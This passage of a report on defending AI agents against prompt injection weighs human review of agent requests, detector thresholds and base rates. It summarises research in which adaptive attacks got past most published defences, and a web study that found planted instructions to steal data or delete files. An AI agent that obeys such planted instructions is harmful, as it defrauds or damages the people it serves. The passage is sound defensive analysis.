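
These results use the unrounded rates. The table compares this with other arrangements. The hours are based on the experiment's median times, used as averages, and exclude phone calls.

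| Arrangement | Harmful approvals a day | Harmless requests refused a day | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description for every request | 2.75 | 82.9 | 4.5 |
| Consequence screen for flagged requests only | 1.36 | 84.1 | 4.6 |
| Consequence screen for every request | 1.21 | 141.0 | 9.2 |
| Flagged requests only, if an adaptive attack cuts detection to 10% | 2.60 | 84.1 | 4.6 |

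If the detector performs as measured, the company halves its harmful approvals but adds about one wrong refusal and seven minutes of reading a day. Showing everyone the consequence screen prevents slightly more harm but doubles the reading time and adds 57 wrong refusals.

In the last row, the attacker can evade the detector, which removes nearly all of its benefit. Using the consequence screen for every request still gives 1.21 harmful approvals, because the screen doesn't depend on a flag. A sensible compromise is to use the consequence screen for every payment or other irreversible action, and to use the detector to choose which of the remaining requests to screen.

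### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks and raises more false alarms. Suppose lowering the threshold in the example raised the detection rate from 90% to 95% and the false alarm rate from 2% to 10%. The detector would flag about 104 requests a day instead of 24. Harmful approvals would fall from 1.36 to 1.29, and wrong refusals would rise from 84.1 to 88.7.

The company should compare what it gains and loses at each step. Moving from no detector to the original threshold adds less than one wrong refusal for each harmful approval it prevents. Moving from there to the lower threshold adds about 60 wrong refusals for each further harmful approval it prevents. Showing the consequence screen for every request, instead of only for those flagged at the original threshold, adds about 370 wrong refusals and 30 hours of reading for each further harmful approval it prevents.

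The acceptable number of wrong refusals depends on what the agent is asking to do. If a wrong refusal wastes a few minutes and a harmful approval costs $18,400, 60 wrong refusals may be well worth accepting to prevent one harmful approval. For requests to rename files, they would be a waste of time. This is a reason to set separate thresholds for different kinds of action instead of one for the whole company.

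To set a threshold, the company can score a sample of its own harmless requests and choose the score that only 2% of them exceed. It should then measure the false alarm rate on later requests that weren't used to set the threshold, because reusing the same requests would make the rate look lower than it is.

### What the example takes for granted

The most doubtful assumption is that reviewers will approve requests at the same rates when only one in 200 is malicious as they did in a test where half were. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. Working reviewers may therefore refuse fewer harmless requests than the test participants did but approve more malicious ones.

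Suppose reviewers approved 90% of unsafe requests with the short description and 70% with the consequence screen. The company would then have 4.5 harmful approvals a day without the detector and 3.6 with it. The detector would still help, but by much less than in the table.

The example also assumes that the attacks a detector misses are no harder for people to recognise than the ones it catches. They may well be harder, since a message that looks like ordinary business can fool both the detector and the reviewer. Reviewers might also treat an unflagged request as having passed a security check, as some participants in the HAT-Lab study took warnings as a sign of good protection.

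On the other hand, reviewers who find that four out of five flags are false may stop taking flags seriously. The experiment's participants never had this experience, because they used the same screen for every decision.

A company can test these assumptions by adding harmless imitations of bad requests to its reviewers' normal work. Software must block the requested action whatever the reviewer answers. At five test requests a day, collecting 300 answers would take 60 working days. Sending more each day would be faster, but it would make bad requests less rare and so undermine the purpose of the test.

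### How common are affected requests?

The base rate of five in 1,000 is invented, and no published figure can replace it. The closest evidence is a study Google published in April 2026. To find text aimed at AI systems, the researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of public web pages that adds snapshots of two to three billion pages a month.

An initial search for well-known prompt injection phrases returned mostly harmless matches, often from research papers or articles explaining the problem. Google's Gemini model then assessed the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

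Many of the remaining examples were pranks, attempts to promote a business or instructions telling AI systems to stay away. The researchers also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several websites with commands meant to delete a user's files. They thought most of these were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%.

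The post doesn't give the number or share of malicious pages, so the starting point for the 32% growth is unknown. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search of public web pages can't cover private emails or invoices. Because the search began with familiar phrases, it would have missed a false statement like the Northgate note.

Even an exact rate of prompt injection in web pages would not give the base rate for review requests, because an agent may read hundreds of pages before it sends one request, and it may ignore a planted instruction. An attacker who targets a particular company can also send it ten false invoices in a week, whatever the average is elsewhere.

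The number of flags is a poor guide to the base rate. In the worked example, the detector flags 2.44% of requests. A detector with a false alarm rate of 2.44% would flag just as many if there were no attacks. A test on 1,000 harmless requests can't reliably distinguish a false alarm rate of 2% from one of 2.44%.

A better method is to investigate a random sample of requests thoroughly, including ones that no detector flagged. But if 300 sampled requests all prove harmless, the base rate could still be 1%, twice the rate in the example. The company should therefore calculate its results for several base rates:

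| Affected requests | True flags per 1,000 requests | False flags per 1,000 requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 | 45 | 19.0 | 70% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 | 20.0 | 0.4% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes with the base rate, so the company can plan its reviewers' workload without knowing that rate. It does need the base rate to tell reviewers how often a flag will be right.

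### When the attacker adapts

A detection rate applies only to the attacks tested, and it can collapse against an adaptive attack. The strongest evidence for this comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

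In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed texts, saw how the defended system responded and revised the most promising attempts. Depending on the defence, the attacker was a language model, an optimisation program or a person.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95–99% |
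| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96–100% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, Prompt Guard, Model Armor | 90–94% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Tests based on a secret | MELON | 95% |
| | DataSentinel | Bypassed in every test |

The rates are not directly comparable because the researchers used different models and benchmarks. In addition, RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, not to stop prompt injection.

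The 94% attack success rate against the detectors is the share of scenarios in which an automated search found at least one working text, with up to 800 attempts per scenario, not the share of attempts that worked. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search typically needed 13 attempts without a defence, 21 with Prompt Guard and 46 with PIGuard. An attacker can then send a working text to many targets.

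The search also received the detector's score after each attempt. An attacker sending invoices to a company would not normally see these scores, but if the company uses a public detector, the attacker can download a copy and test attacks on it.

The agent's model made a large difference. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence and 49% with PIGuard, and its success rate was no higher than 81% against any defence on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues think more attempts would have raised these figures. PIGuard stopped some attacks, but it also reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

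Human attackers found weaknesses that the automated search missed. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares many people's attempts with a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

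The worked example's 10% detection rate is only an illustration, and these results don't provide a figure to replace it. But they show that a company should include a row like that in its own calculations. It should also let skilled testers study the defence and attack it repeatedly, then report how the success rate rises with the number of attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

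Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Google, which makes Model Armor, is similarly cautious about the wider problem. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that developers don't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. Gavish was describing Google's approach to its office software, not responding to the attack on Model Armor.

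Some newer detectors did better than these in Liu's 2026 retest, but the retest used only existing attacks, so it doesn't show whether they would detect adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade them. Horizon-Labs' 100% on τ-bench makes it worth testing against an adaptive attack, but doesn't replace that test.

### Rules enforced outside the model

An attacker can't simply use better wording to persuade software that decides which actions an agent may take. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, but an ordinary software filter that checked each response before the user received it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

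Dividing 3 by 15,000 suggests a leak rate below 0.02%, but only for attacks like those in the test. Recognising a known secret in a response is also much easier than deciding whether finance really confirmed a bank account.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent, a defence that controls actions by checking every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can relax them during a task. The adaptive attack targeted that model by making the harmful action look like a normal, authorised part of the work.

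The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and the tasks came from three parts of AgentDojo. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, averaged over three runs.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

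The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, but this may be due more to the attack than to Progent. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that making the instruction look harmless also made the agent less likely to follow it. The office tasks can't be used to judge the defence, because the agent ignored the attacks even without it.

They say the result is consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder to defeat, but does not establish it. They tested one defence on a weak model with one hand-written attack, using only eight user tasks from each part of AgentDojo, and the work had not been peer reviewed. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. A stronger attack might achieve its goal using only actions that the rules allow.

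Progent also cut the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. A company comparing such a system with a detector should measure completed tasks as well as blocked attacks.

Some tasks require the agent to act on outside material, such as an amount on an invoice. Narisetty and colleagues point out that current systems often handle these tasks by asking the user to approve the action, which gives the attacker a chance to mislead the user. They recommend reporting how often a defence asks for approval. For the Northgate payment, a test of such a system would have to continue until the clerk answers, and count approval of the fraudulent account as a failure even if every rule worked as written.
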